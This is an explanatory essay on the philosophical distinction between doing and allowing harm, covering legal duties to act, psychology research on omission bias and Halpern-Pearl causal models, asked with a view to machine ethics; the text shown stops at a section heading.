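# Acts, omissions and machine ethics: what formal models of causation and harm can encode

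## What is the difference between doing harm and allowing it, and why would a machine need it?

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. In one case, a man pushes another into a pond, where he drowns. In a second case, a jogger passes a pond in which a man is drowning, could pull him out, and runs on. In both cases, a man dies who would have lived if someone else had acted differently. People usually judge the push to be worse, and psychologists have tried to measure how much worse. Many philosophers agree that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, a principle called the doctrine of doing and allowing. Camilla Colombo's *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (2024) treats these two cases as clear-cut and contrasts them with cases where people's classifications shift with the wording or with what they expect to happen.

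An act is something an agent does, and an omission is something the agent could have done but did not do. An agent does harm by bringing it about, and allows harm by letting it happen when the agent could have prevented it. In the pond cases, the harm is done by an act, the push, and allowed by an omission, the jogger's failure to rescue the man. The jogger is moving, but the man dies because the jogger does not rescue him.

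The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not always match the distinction between acts and omissions. A parent who starves a baby by not feeding it has only omitted something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* lists failing to feed one's children among the appalling cases of letting die. Colombo also calls it allowing, but she reports that people often class it as harming the baby. If those people are right, one can do harm by an omission. Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article on abortion started the modern debate, gave the example of an actor who fails to turn up, who generally spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. In Jonathan Bennett's opposite case, a benefactor calls her attorney to cancel a direct debit, and a starving child dies as a result. She acts, yet she seems only to allow the death. Philosophers dispute both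 examples, but such cases already make it hard to separate doing harm from allowing it by checking whether a limb or a motor moved.

Machine ethics is the field that tries to give programs and robots a way to take moral considerations into account when they choose. Its best-known rule is the First Law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Law treats the two alike, so a robot that took it literally would break it whatever it did if it could save two people only by killing a third. Without the clause on inaction, the robot would be allowed to watch a child drown. Whoever writes such a rule therefore has to decide which harms count as coming from inaction, and whether they weigh as much as injuries.

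A designer could avoid the distinction between doing and allowing harm by having the machine minimise harm, however it comes about. Fiona Woollard mentions this approach in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* but doubts it, since it may also matter whether an agent does the harm or merely allows it. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine should give the distinction any weight, but a machine that does needs a way to tell the two apart.

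Human practice does not provide a ready-made distinction between doing and allowing harm that applies to machines. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard considers a driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian and who is too scared to swerve. People would still say that he does harm, although he does nothing, because they treat the car as an extension of his body. Nobody has quite that relationship with a driverless car. Woollard thinks there may be no single correct answer yet about who, if anyone, does what the car does, and that people may have to settle the question by convention.

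### Where the line lies

A rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third, Charlie, in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the two will die. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, takes it that she may drive on. If the boulder instead blocks the road, and she can get through in time only by pushing it down onto Charlie, the choice is still between two lives and one, but pushing seems impermissible. An account of the difference between doing and allowing harm has to classify driving past as allowing harm and pushing the boulder as doing it, and explain why.

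The obvious way to tell doing harm from allowing it is to check whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed, but this test gets some cases wrong. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction, considers the test. It gives the right result for the worker on the mountain: without him, Charlie still dies under the rolling boulder but survives the stationary one. But Kagan also describes a king's youngest son who squanders his inheritance, begs his elder brother, the new king, for food, and starves when the brother refuses. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so the test wrongly counts the refusal as a killing.

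Foot looked at how the agent stands to the sequence of events that ends in the harm. An agent can

- initiate the sequence, as by pushing the boulder,
- sustain it, keeping it going when it would have stopped,
- enable it, by removing something that would have held it back, or
- forbear to prevent it, by leaving it to run.

Foot counts initiating or sustaining a harmful sequence of events as doing harm, and she counts enabling the sequence or forbearing to prevent it as allowing harm. Enabling can mean removing an obstacle, which is an act, so her distinction is not the same as the one between acts and omissions.

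Warren Quinn objected to Foot's account with the case of a man who usually fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He allowed the death, but it sounds odd to say that a deadly sequence was already under way when he left. Woollard answers that the timing doesn't matter as long as the sequence is independent of the agent in the appropriate way. This cannot mean causal independence, because in the usual case of allowing, the harm would not have happened had the agent behaved differently. Woollard thinks Foot's account is the most promising one, but incomplete because it leaves the appropriate kind of independence undefined.

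Quinn's own proposal depends on the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. If that contribution is an action, the agent does harm, which Quinn calls harmful positive agency; if it is an inaction, the agent only allows harm. When the worker drives past, her driving explains Charlie's death only by explaining why she did not free him. Her most direct contribution is her failure to free him, so she allows the death. When she pushes the boulder, the push is her most direct contribution, so she does harm. Quinn also counts an object's action as the agent's own if the agent controls the object and intends what it does. Suppose a man travelling by train to rescue five people sees somebody on the track. He could stop the train but does not, because he wants it to take him to the five. On Quinn's view he kills, although he has only sat still. Woollard doubts that control and intention are enough.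 Someone who could block a log rolling towards his enemy, but lets it roll because he wants the enemy hurt, has both control and intention, yet he seems only to allow the injury.

Bennett's more basic complaint was that Quinn had not explained what makes pushing an action and failing to help an inaction. He argued that the push could also be described as an omission, the omission to leave the boulder where it was. Quinn thought the difference needed no further analysis. A human reader may accept this, but a programmer cannot, because a program starts from a list of options, and a bare list does not mark which ones are inactions.

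Bennett's account doesn't rely on a prior notion of action, which makes it the easiest of these to imagine as code. Bennett considers all the ways the agent could have moved at the time. If most of them would not have led to the harm, the agent's relevance to it is positive, which is roughly what others call doing. If most of them would have led to it, the relevance is negative. Pouring salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, since few of the possible movements would have killed it, while leaving a slug in the path of a car is negatively relevant, since most of the possible movements would have ended in its death.

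Quinn replied with a case in which Henry will set off a bomb and kill Bill if he keeps perfectly still, because dust will then settle on a tiny circuit. Nearly every movement would save Bill, so Henry's stillness is positive on Bennett's count, though intuitively he only allows the death. If the bomb is instead wired to a motion detector, almost any movement kills Bill, so Bennett's count classifies Henry as negative when he waves an arm. Bennett defended his view by arguing that stillness is almost the only route to an interesting result only in very contrived situations, and so people conclude too quickly that keeping still is always allowing. He offered a case in which an agent finds himself sitting on a patient's chest and suffocates her by not moving.

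Frances Howard-Snyder's assassin case is a harder counterexample to answer. Sassan shoots Victor dead, but a second assassin, Baxter, was watching and would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Victor would still have died given most of the ways Sassan could have moved, so Bennett's account absurdly implies that Sassan is only negatively relevant to the death. Bennett suggested that the relevant harm is Victor's death at that precise moment. Howard-Snyder then changed the case so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same moment. Kagan's test fails here too, as does any other test based on whether the harm would have happened without the agent. Woollard attributes the failure to an assumption behind all such tests, that whoever does or allows a harm must make the difference to whether it occurs.

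Woollard's own account builds on Foot's sequences and tries to say what belongs to one. As Woollard summarises it, an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the harm. A fact is substantial if it is positive (something is the case, rather than is not) or if it runs against a normal presupposition, something people take so much for granted that it goes without saying. Suppose that Bob, dying of a snakebite, clears his road to hospital by pushing a boulder onto Victor. Bob pushes, the boulder rolls and it hits Victor, so the chain is unbroken and Bob does harm. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob declines to park his car in front of it, his only link to the death is that his car was not there. This is a negative fact about Bob's own property, so he allows the death. Woollard ties the moral importance of the distinction to ownership.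 A laptop is not really its owner's if others may use it whenever they like, or if the owner must type out strangers' work on it whenever they would gain more than the owner would lose. Bodies are similar, so people need both protection against harm and permission to allow some harms. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of the book in which she developed the account, argues that her use of normal presuppositions seemingly leaves her unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm.

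Ownership matters most when an agent removes a barrier. In an example of Jeff McMahan's, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy does harm. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, McMahan holds that he merely allows the jumper to die. The enemy's malice could explain the difference, so Woollard compares two cases with the same motive. In both, a private citizen takes the net to save his wife from another fire, and the only difference is who owns the net. Woollard still holds that he allows harm if the net is his own and does harm if it is the jumper's.

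Philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier to harm counts as doing or allowing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn and Bennett treat every such removal as doing, Samuel Rickless treats every one as allowing, and several others want a third category. These cases cannot be dismissed as oddities, because the trigger in many guns works by removing a barrier. If Woollard is right, two agents can make the same movement with the same physical result and only one of them does harm, and we could not tell which from a complete record of the forces involved. Colombo (2018) reaches a similar view from her own survey in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*. She tried to keep the descriptive question separate from the moral one, but found that the most promising descriptions already contained moral considerations.

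### Whether the line matters

Being able to distinguish doing harm from allowing it does not show that the difference matters morally. Bennett drew the distinction and concluded that it has no moral importance in itself. He thought killing tends to seem worse than letting die because it tends to be easier to avoid, and that if the two were equally hard to avoid, with all else equal, neither would be morally worse. A defender of the distinction cannot settle the matter by defining killing as worse than letting die. That would leave the question unanswered and make it hard to see how killing in self-defence could be acceptable.

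James Rachels posed the classic challenge to this distinction in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his own young cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels intends the cases to be alike in every other way. He expects readers to find Smith no worse than Jones, and infers that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If killings typically seem worse, he argues, some other feature must explain why.

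Some critics think Rachels gets the cases wrong. Scott Hill points out that Jones could either kill or let die, while Smith did not have the option of merely letting die. A third man, who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him drown, seems worse than both. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life. Both replies rest on further intuitions, which somebody who sides with Rachels may not share. Kagan shares Rachels's conclusion but attacks his argument for it. The inference assumes that a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair of cases, as if each factor added a fixed amount to a total.

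Quinn's reply concedes the most and probably helps the doctrine the most. He compares a person's right not to have the police enter their home with their right not to have ordinary citizens enter it. A police entry takes less to justify, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen. How much it takes to justify an act is therefore separate from how bad the act is without justification. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they can be equally wicked even though doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A machine that has to choose between options needs the standard of justification, and how much to blame it afterwards is a separate question.

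Woollard also defends the doctrine by pointing to the consequences of rejecting it. If doing harm and allowing it are morally equivalent, then either people may kill to protect their personal projects, much as they may now decline to give to charity for the sake of those projects, or they must make constant sacrifices to save strangers. Few people would accept either conclusion, though that does not prove that the doctrine is true.

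### The legal position

In cases like these, criminal courts convict someone for an omission only if he had a duty to act and failed in it. The common law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, so the jogger, however callous, would usually go free. In R v Pittwood (1902), the defendant kept the gate at a railway crossing in England. He failed to close it, and a train hit a cart and killed its driver. The jury found him guilty of manslaughter, and Mr Justice Wright held that a duty to act could arise from a contract, even though Pittwood's contract was with his employer and not with the people who used the road. Parents have a duty towards their children, so a court can convict a parent who lets a baby starve.

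English law can also class a bodily movement as an omission. When a doctor switches off a ventilator at the request of a competent patient, the doctor brings about a death, but the law treats this as an omission because it ends a treatment. A lethal injection would be an act. As with the net, somebody has to add a fact that is missing from any description of the machinery, in this case a duty or the status of a treatment.

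### A causal model of the pond

Formal work on these questions starts from causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that says how its value depends on the others. For the push into the pond two variables will do. Let P be 1 if the man pushes and 0 if he does not, and let D be 1 if the other man drowns and 0 if he does not. The modeller takes the value of P as given, and D has the equation

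D = P.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever its own equation would give, and leaves the other equations alone, so we can see what else would change. In the story, P is 1, so D is 1. If we set P to 0, the equation gives D = 0. The push is therefore a but-for cause of the drowning, meaning that the drowning would not have occurred without it. Intervening on D does not change P. If a passer-by rescues the man, D is 0, but somebody still pushed him. The equals sign therefore has a direction that it lacks in ordinary algebra, since D depends on P but not the reverse.

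The same model applies to the jogger. Let P be 1 if he passes by and 0 if he stops and pulls the man out. The equation is still D = P, and intervening to set P to 0 still changes D to 0, so passing by is a but-for cause of the drowning, just as the push was. Colombo describes the resulting dilemma. If omissions are not causes, the jogger has no more to do with the death than somebody brushing his teeth at home. If they are causes because they pass this test, nothing distinguishes them from acts.

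Charlotte Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, distinguishes making a difference to a harm from causally contributing to it, and notes that doing and allowing can make the same difference. The but-for test measures only the difference, which is also why it fails in Sassan's case. Because Baxter is waiting, Victor dies even if Sassan holds his fire, so the shot that killed Victor is not a but-for cause of his death. To count that shot as a cause, a modeller needs a better definition of cause. To tell the push from the run, the modeller needs either more detail about how the man came to drown or information about which value of P people would normally expect.

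## How do people judge harmful acts and harmful omissions?

Anyone building a formal model to distinguish the push from the jogger's run needs to know which judgments it should match. Psychologists have collected such judgments since the 1980s, mostly by giving people two versions of a story, one in which somebody harms a person by an act and one in which he lets the same harm happen by an omission. Many people rate the act as worse, which psychologists call omission bias. They also use the term for a preference for doing nothing when acting would turn out better. The word "bias" implies that these people are mistaken. A believer in the doctrine of doing and allowing would deny that, but a modeller can use the data without settling the question.

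### Choosing to do nothing

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, not necessarily the ones who would have died of the disease. The students named the highest risk from the vaccine at which a government should still make it compulsory. Somebody who cared only about the number of deaths would accept a risk of 9 in 10,000, because the programme would still save one child in every 10,000. Only 9% of the students accepted a risk that high, and 23% would accept no risk.

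Ritov and Baron then changed one fact, asking the students to suppose that the vaccine kills only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. The share who accepted the maximum risk rose from 9% to 47%, although the death totals had not changed. The but-for test alone cannot explain this. In the first version, a child who dies of the vaccine would have lived if the government had decided differently, and so would a child who dies of the disease for want of a vaccine. The students seem to have compared vaccination with doing nothing, and to have objected to making any child worse off.

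In another of their experiments, 40 students wrote down the number of flu deaths per 100,000 children above which they would vaccinate their own child. The average answer was 2,584 when the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000 and 10,693 when it killed 1,000. A few very large answers can pull up the average of a free response, so these figures may overstate the typical answer. Critics have also argued that people struggle to weigh one small probability against another, and that a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a better measure. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed the whole interpretation, and participants in their own study leaned towards vaccinating.

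The effect is smaller when the choice is simpler. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, described an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment with a 15% chance of causing the same damage. People rated doing nothing above the treatment in 13% of comparisons. With the risks swapped, they rated the more dangerous treatment above doing nothing in only 2%. A few people will therefore accept a higher risk of harm to avoid acting, but most will not. Ritov and Baron likewise describe the people who show the bias as a substantial minority, but this is hard to reconcile with their own first experiment, where four in five students stopped short of the maximum risk.

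### Judging what somebody else did

People distinguish acts from omissions more often when they judge another person than when they choose between two risks. In the best-known story from Spranca and colleagues, John, an amateur tennis player, is about to play a professional, Ivan, in a club final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Ivan is allergic. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when Ivan orders it unprompted. Of 57 students who read all the endings side by side, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than either of two versions of the recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police, so that they charge the wrong driver, or says nothing while they charge him. The silence was rated as less bad by 39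 students (68%) and as worse by none. Among students who made a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale, but individual gaps ranged from 1 to 70 points.

John may seem to want the harm more when he recommends the dressing than when he keeps quiet. Spranca and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which he is about to recommend it when Ivan orders it himself. Out of 36 new participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still rated the recommendation as worse, and none rated the silence as worse. In the matching version of the witness story, the number was five of 33. The effect persisted, but in far fewer people than before. Part of the drop may have other causes, since Spranca and colleagues also changed how they asked the question and no longer told people how the story ended.

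Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, separated the act from two of its usual companions, intention and physical contact. They built pairs of stories that differ in one respect only. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. They paired Evan with each of three others:

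- Jeff refrains from pulling a lever that would keep the man from falling, so the pair differs in action.
- Dennis diverts the boxcar onto a side track to save the five, and the same lever happens to drop the man onto that track, so the pair differs in whether the harm is a means or a side effect.
- Frank pushes the man with his hands, so the pair differs in contact.

Cushman and colleagues analysed ratings from 332 people, who judged how permissible each piece of conduct was on a scale from 1 to 7. The study used six pairs of stories for each of three factors: action, intention and contact. In all six action pairs, people judged the act less permissible than the omission, so the effect does not depend on a difference in intention or contact. Its size depended heavily on the story. Cohen's d, the gap between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings, ran from 0.13 to 0.84.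 Intention also mattered, with d between 0.15 and 0.70. The doctrine of double effect draws on the same distinction, holding that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm used as a means is not. A model that encoded only the difference between acts and omissions would therefore miss much of what people respond to, even in these simple stories.

Cushman and colleagues also asked people to justify their ratings. For the action pairs, 81% of justifications named a difference that could account for the ratings, compared with 32% for the intention pairs. A designer could therefore get something close to a rule about acts and omissions by asking people, but this would work much less well for double effect. Even so, people may not have used the rule they state. Cushman and Young (2011) point out that a philosophical principle can describe someone's judgments even if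 they never reasoned from it.

### How large and how general the effect is

In the original tennis experiment, the students read all the endings, so they could see what the experimenters were comparing. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated it in a preregistered study with 313 Americans recruited online, each of whom read only one ending of each story. People who read about the act still rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission, with d = 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the witness story.

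A d of 0.45 is moderate. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who had read about the act would give a harsher rating than a random person who had read about the omission about 62 times in 100. A model that always ranks the act as worse can match the averages, but its ranking will differ from many people's judgments.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2021), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found almost the same figure, 0.45, on a measure very close to d. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the average effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to large. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, which fits the contrast between the tennis story and the medical treatment. Some of their checks suggested that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after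 most of the corrections for this.

Individual studies differ even more than the interval suggests. In an earlier analysis, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, Yeung and colleagues estimated that about 94% of the variation between results was not due to chance in sampling. Some studies found almost no effect, or the opposite one. (The average in that analysis was 0.80, which the published figure replaces.) Yeung and colleagues left out trolley cases, in which the act harms one group of people and the omission another, so their average is weak evidence about the footbridge case. They suspect that the effect depends partly on whether the agent has a special responsibility for the victim, but 21 samples were too few to be sure. Such responsibility would be the psychological counterpart of the duty courts look for.

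Most of these participants were Western, and many were students or people recruited online. In *Mayan morality*, Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) gave similar dilemmas to a rural Mayan population, who did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions. Xu, Bostyn and Roets (2026), in *The roots of omission bias*, found the usual pattern among Chinese participants, who condemned harmful acts even more strongly than Americans did. If the Mayan result holds up, it is a problem for attempts to derive the moral difference from causal structure, because the causal structure of a story is the same for every reader.

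In *Is there really an omission effect?* (2016), Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter argue that the effect is not a basic moral disposition and occurs only in complex moral situations. They also question two standard explanations: that people see omissions as less causal, and that people overextend a rule that works in ordinary life, where those who fail to help often do not know that they could. Jamison and colleagues treat the generality of the effect as an open question and offer their replication as evidence for it. The replication hardly answers Willemsen and Reuter's objection, because its plot is complex, with a rival, a waiter and a victim who places his own order. The lever stories of Cushman and colleagues match more features, but people still have to weigh one life against five. The effect is well supported in cases like these, but a model's builders should not assume that people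 would make the same distinction in a case with one agent, one victim and nothing else at stake.

### Wrongness, blame and causation

People can think two agents behaved equally badly but that one did more to cause the harm. Experiments on omissions measure at least three judgments that a model could try to predict: how wrong the conduct was, how much the agent is to blame or should pay, and how far the agent caused the outcome. Jamison and colleagues collected separate ratings, and the size of the gap between acts and omissions depended on which judgment people were rating.

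| What people rated | Tennis story (d) | Witness story (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Immorality | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Compensation for the victim | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| "Causality" | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Intention | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Every gap reflects a higher rating for the act than for the omission. The causality figures need careful interpretation, however, because Jamison and colleagues asked people whether John understood that his behaviour would affect Ivan as it did, which is closer to a question about John's knowledge than about what caused the stomach ache.

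Spranca and colleagues asked about causation directly. Of 26 students who showed omission bias in the tennis story and gave clear answers, 22 said that John played a greater causal role when he recommended the dressing than when he stayed silent, and that this was a good reason for judging him more harshly. Of 15 who showed no bias, nine said that his causal role was the same in both cases and that this was why they judged him the same. One student wrote that the silent John does not plant the seed but only lets it grow. Causal and moral judgments clearly go together in these answers, but the answers cannot show which comes first. A student may rate John harshly and cite causation only when asked to explain the rating.

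The same asymmetry appears in cases with no moral stakes. Suppose a company sends free samples to everyone on a mailing list. It sounds natural to say that someone who joined the list got a sample because they changed their subscription, but odd to say that someone already on the list got one because they didn't change theirs. The but-for test treats the two choices alike, because either person would have gone without the sample had they chosen differently.

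A formal definition of cause should therefore be compared with people's causal judgments, and a program that decides what an agent may do should be compared with permissibility ratings like those Cushman and colleagues collected. If Quinn is right to separate justification from wickedness, a model that predicted blame perfectly could still be a poor guide to what a machine may do.

### What people respond to

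Spranca and colleagues also varied features that usually differ between acts and omissions. Some of these are close to the philosophers' tests, such as Kagan's test of whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. In one story, a soldier wants to avoid a difficult mission and so does not want a radio message to get through. In one ending, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it. In another, he happens to be blocking the antenna with his body and stays where he is. He does nothing in either ending, but only in the first would the message have been lost if he had not been there. Fourteen of 27 people rated blocking the antenna as worse, and nobody rated it as better. For about half of these people, then, one omission can be worse than another because of the agent's causal role.

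People also disagreed, as philosophers do, about removing barriers. In one scenario, an angry man wants his neighbour's parked car to roll down a hill. If the brakes work, he can push the car. If they are faulty, he can remove a rock from its path or fail to put one there. Eighteen of the 27 people rated removing the rock as worse than failing to place it. Nine rated pushing the car as worse than removing the rock, and the other 18 rated the two the same. Most people thus seem to agree with Quinn and Bennett, who count every removal as doing, though a third of the 27 placed removal between doing and allowing.

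Bennett's count of possible movements poorly describes what people care about. In a story by Spranca and colleagues, an official could protect a guilty friend by appointing a weak prosecutor, and either nine of the ten candidates were weak or only one was. When 20 people compared endings that differed only in this number, almost none saw a moral difference. This fits Bennett's own view that the count is morally irrelevant. All these groups were small, so the results are only hints about which variables a model should include.

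### The point of comparison

If people judge an act against what would have happened otherwise, a model has to specify what "otherwise" means. It might mean that the agent does nothing, or that things stay as they are. The two usually coincide, so Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated them with stories in which things change unless somebody acts. People preferred inaction even when it brought change. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes when these came from action rather than inaction, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo. In these stories, at least, people treated doing nothing as the default.

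How much worse people judge a harmful act than a harmful omission depends on the outcome, so a model cannot reproduce their judgments simply by subtracting a fixed penalty from every act. Spranca and colleagues described a mechanic, Sam, who sees a train rolling towards some workmen and could switch it to another track, where there are others. Of 32 people, 21 ranked Sam lower for switching the train from two men to three than for leaving it on course for three. A fixed penalty would also make him rank lower for switching the train from three men to two than for leaving it on course for two, but nine people ranked him lower for this switch and ten ranked him higher. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, found a similar asymmetry. People always rated an act that led to the worse outcome below an omission that led to it, but the difference shrank or reversed when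 the outcome was the better one.

### Saving and killing

Wording can also change the baseline people use to judge outcomes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. As Colombo recounts, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and 78% chose the gamble. People who read about lives saved seem to start from a baseline in which everyone dies and count the 200 as a gain, while those who read about deaths seem to start from one in which everyone lives. The philosopher Tamara Horowitz connected this with the doctrine of doing and allowing, arguing that the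 second wording makes the certain programme look like doing harm. Neither programme is an omission, though, so the experiment is evidence about the baseline and only indirectly about acts and omissions.

Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill (1996) tested how wording affects judgments of a trolley case. A bystander can let a trolley run over five people or throw a switch so that it runs over one. One group read that throwing the switch would kill one person and that leaving it would kill five. The other read that throwing it would save five and that doing nothing would save one. People agreed more strongly with almost every statement when it was worded in terms of saving, and they were more willing to approve of throwing the switch. On the whole they approved of throwing it under either wording, so the wording changed only how strongly they approved. Since the saving wording raised agreement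 with nearly every statement, people may simply like the word "save" and not have reclassified the act as a way of allowing harm.

Framing effects on moral choices are common but probably modest. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. The average effect was d = 0.50, about the size of omission bias, but it fell to 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

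Kahneman and Tversky's two programmes have the same consequences under both descriptions, so a causal model of them has the same variables and equations under both. A system that uses only the model must therefore give the same answer each time, although people's answers change with the wording. To predict those answers, its designers can add a baseline that depends on the wording. If they want the system to advise people, they have to fix the baseline themselves and treat some of people's answers as mistakes, but they can't determine from the experiments which ones are mistaken.

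## Can a causal model tell an act from an omission?

A better definition of cause than the but-for test can count Sassan's shot as a cause of Victor's death, even though Baxter was waiting to fire. It still doesn't distinguish between the two men at the pond, because anything that passes the but-for test also counts as a cause under the better definition. A modeller who wants to distinguish the push from the jogger's run has to add something to the equations.

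### A definition of actual cause

An influential definition of actual cause comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. His version applies to a model M in a context u, which fixes everything the model takes as given, such as whether Sassan decides to shoot. Let X = x be the candidate cause, where X may be one variable or several, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

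- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: for some set K of variables, whose actual values are k, and some other value x′ of X, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, K ← k] ¬φ.
- AC3: no smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

The sign ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and context, the square brackets contain interventions, and ¬ means "not". AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 requires that the outcome would not have happened if X had taken some other value while the variables in K were held at their actual values. When K is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 rules out irrelevant additions to the cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

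In Sassan's case, let S be 1 if he shoots, B be 1 if Baxter shoots, and D be 1 if Victor dies. Baxter shoots only if Sassan does not, so B = 1 − S, and either shot kills, so D = max(S, B). In the story, S is 1, B is 0 and D is 1. If we change only S to 0, B becomes 1 and Victor still dies, which is why the but-for test fails. AC2 lets us hold B at 0, because Baxter never fired. With B held there, setting S to 0 gives D = 0, so Sassan's shot is an actual cause. The result is the same even if Baxter's bullet would have arrived at the same moment.

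The result depends on having a variable for whether Baxter fired. Suppose the modeller records only that Baxter was ready, with R = 1, and writes D = max(S, R). Freezing R at its actual value then leaves Victor dead whatever Sassan does. Only the values of S and R together meet AC2, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. That would be reasonable if both men had fired and either bullet had been enough, but it is wrong here. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the missing variable to evidence in court. A lawyer who wants to show that one gunman and not the other killed a man has to point to something that would have been different if the other had done it, such as the side on which the bullet entered.

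### The poisoner and the bodyguard

Alice poisons a drink. The victim's bodyguard has an antidote but does not give it, and the victim dies. Colombo models this case with three variables. A is 1 if Alice poisons the drink, B is 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and D is 1 if the victim dies. The equation is

D = A ∧ ¬B,

so the victim dies if Alice poisons the drink and the bodyguard does not give the antidote. In the story, A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1, so AC1 holds for both agents. Setting A to 0 gives D = 0, and so does setting B to 1, with nothing frozen in either case, so AC2 holds for both as well. Each candidate is a single variable, which takes care of AC3. Both the poisoning and the withholding are therefore actual causes of the death. Halpern proves that the same goes for every but-for cause, since K can always be empty. His definition can add causes that the but-for test misses,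 but it never removes one.

The equation seems to mark the difference between the two, since B has a "not" in front of it and A does not. But the "not" comes from the modeller's choice of name. Let W be 1 if the bodyguard withholds the antidote and 0 if he gives it. The story is the same, and the equation becomes

D = A ∧ W.

A and W now play the same role in the equation, and both equal 1. A definition of cause that uses only the equations and the actual values therefore cannot distinguish the poisoning from the omission. Renaming can also turn Alice's act into an apparent omission. If C is 1 when she leaves the drink clean, then D = ¬C ∧ ¬B, and she too seems to have killed by failing to do something.

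A modeller who wanted 1 always to stand for an act would first have to sort the acts from the omissions. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath is doing something or merely not breathing. *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* extends this doubt to every event. On its account, if a gardener naps when he should be watering a plant, "the gardener's napping" and "the gardener's not watering the plant" name the same event, and only the names are positive or negative. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held a related view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), they thought that a sentence such as "he did not pull the signal" describes the world as much as a positive sentence does, but through a contrast.

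Adding detail to the model doesn't by itself distinguish an act from an omission either. The modeller can add a variable for the poison reaching the victim's blood, but he can also add one for the antidote being absent from it, and then rename that variable too.

Halpern and Hitchcock use the term "problem of isomorphism" for the general difficulty that two stories can share their equations although people judge the causes differently. In one story, a forest burns down if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match, and both happen. In the other, a victim survives if an assassin leaves his coffee unpoisoned or a bodyguard adds an antidote. The assassin has a change of heart and the bodyguard adds the antidote, so both conditions hold and the equations match those for the fire. Most people would count the match among the causes of the fire, but few would say that the antidote caused the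 victim to survive, since there was no poison to neutralise. Halpern's 2015 definition reduces the conflict with these judgments because it counts neither the match nor the antidote as a cause on its own. It still counts each as part of a cause, so it doesn't distinguish the two stories.

### Too many omissions

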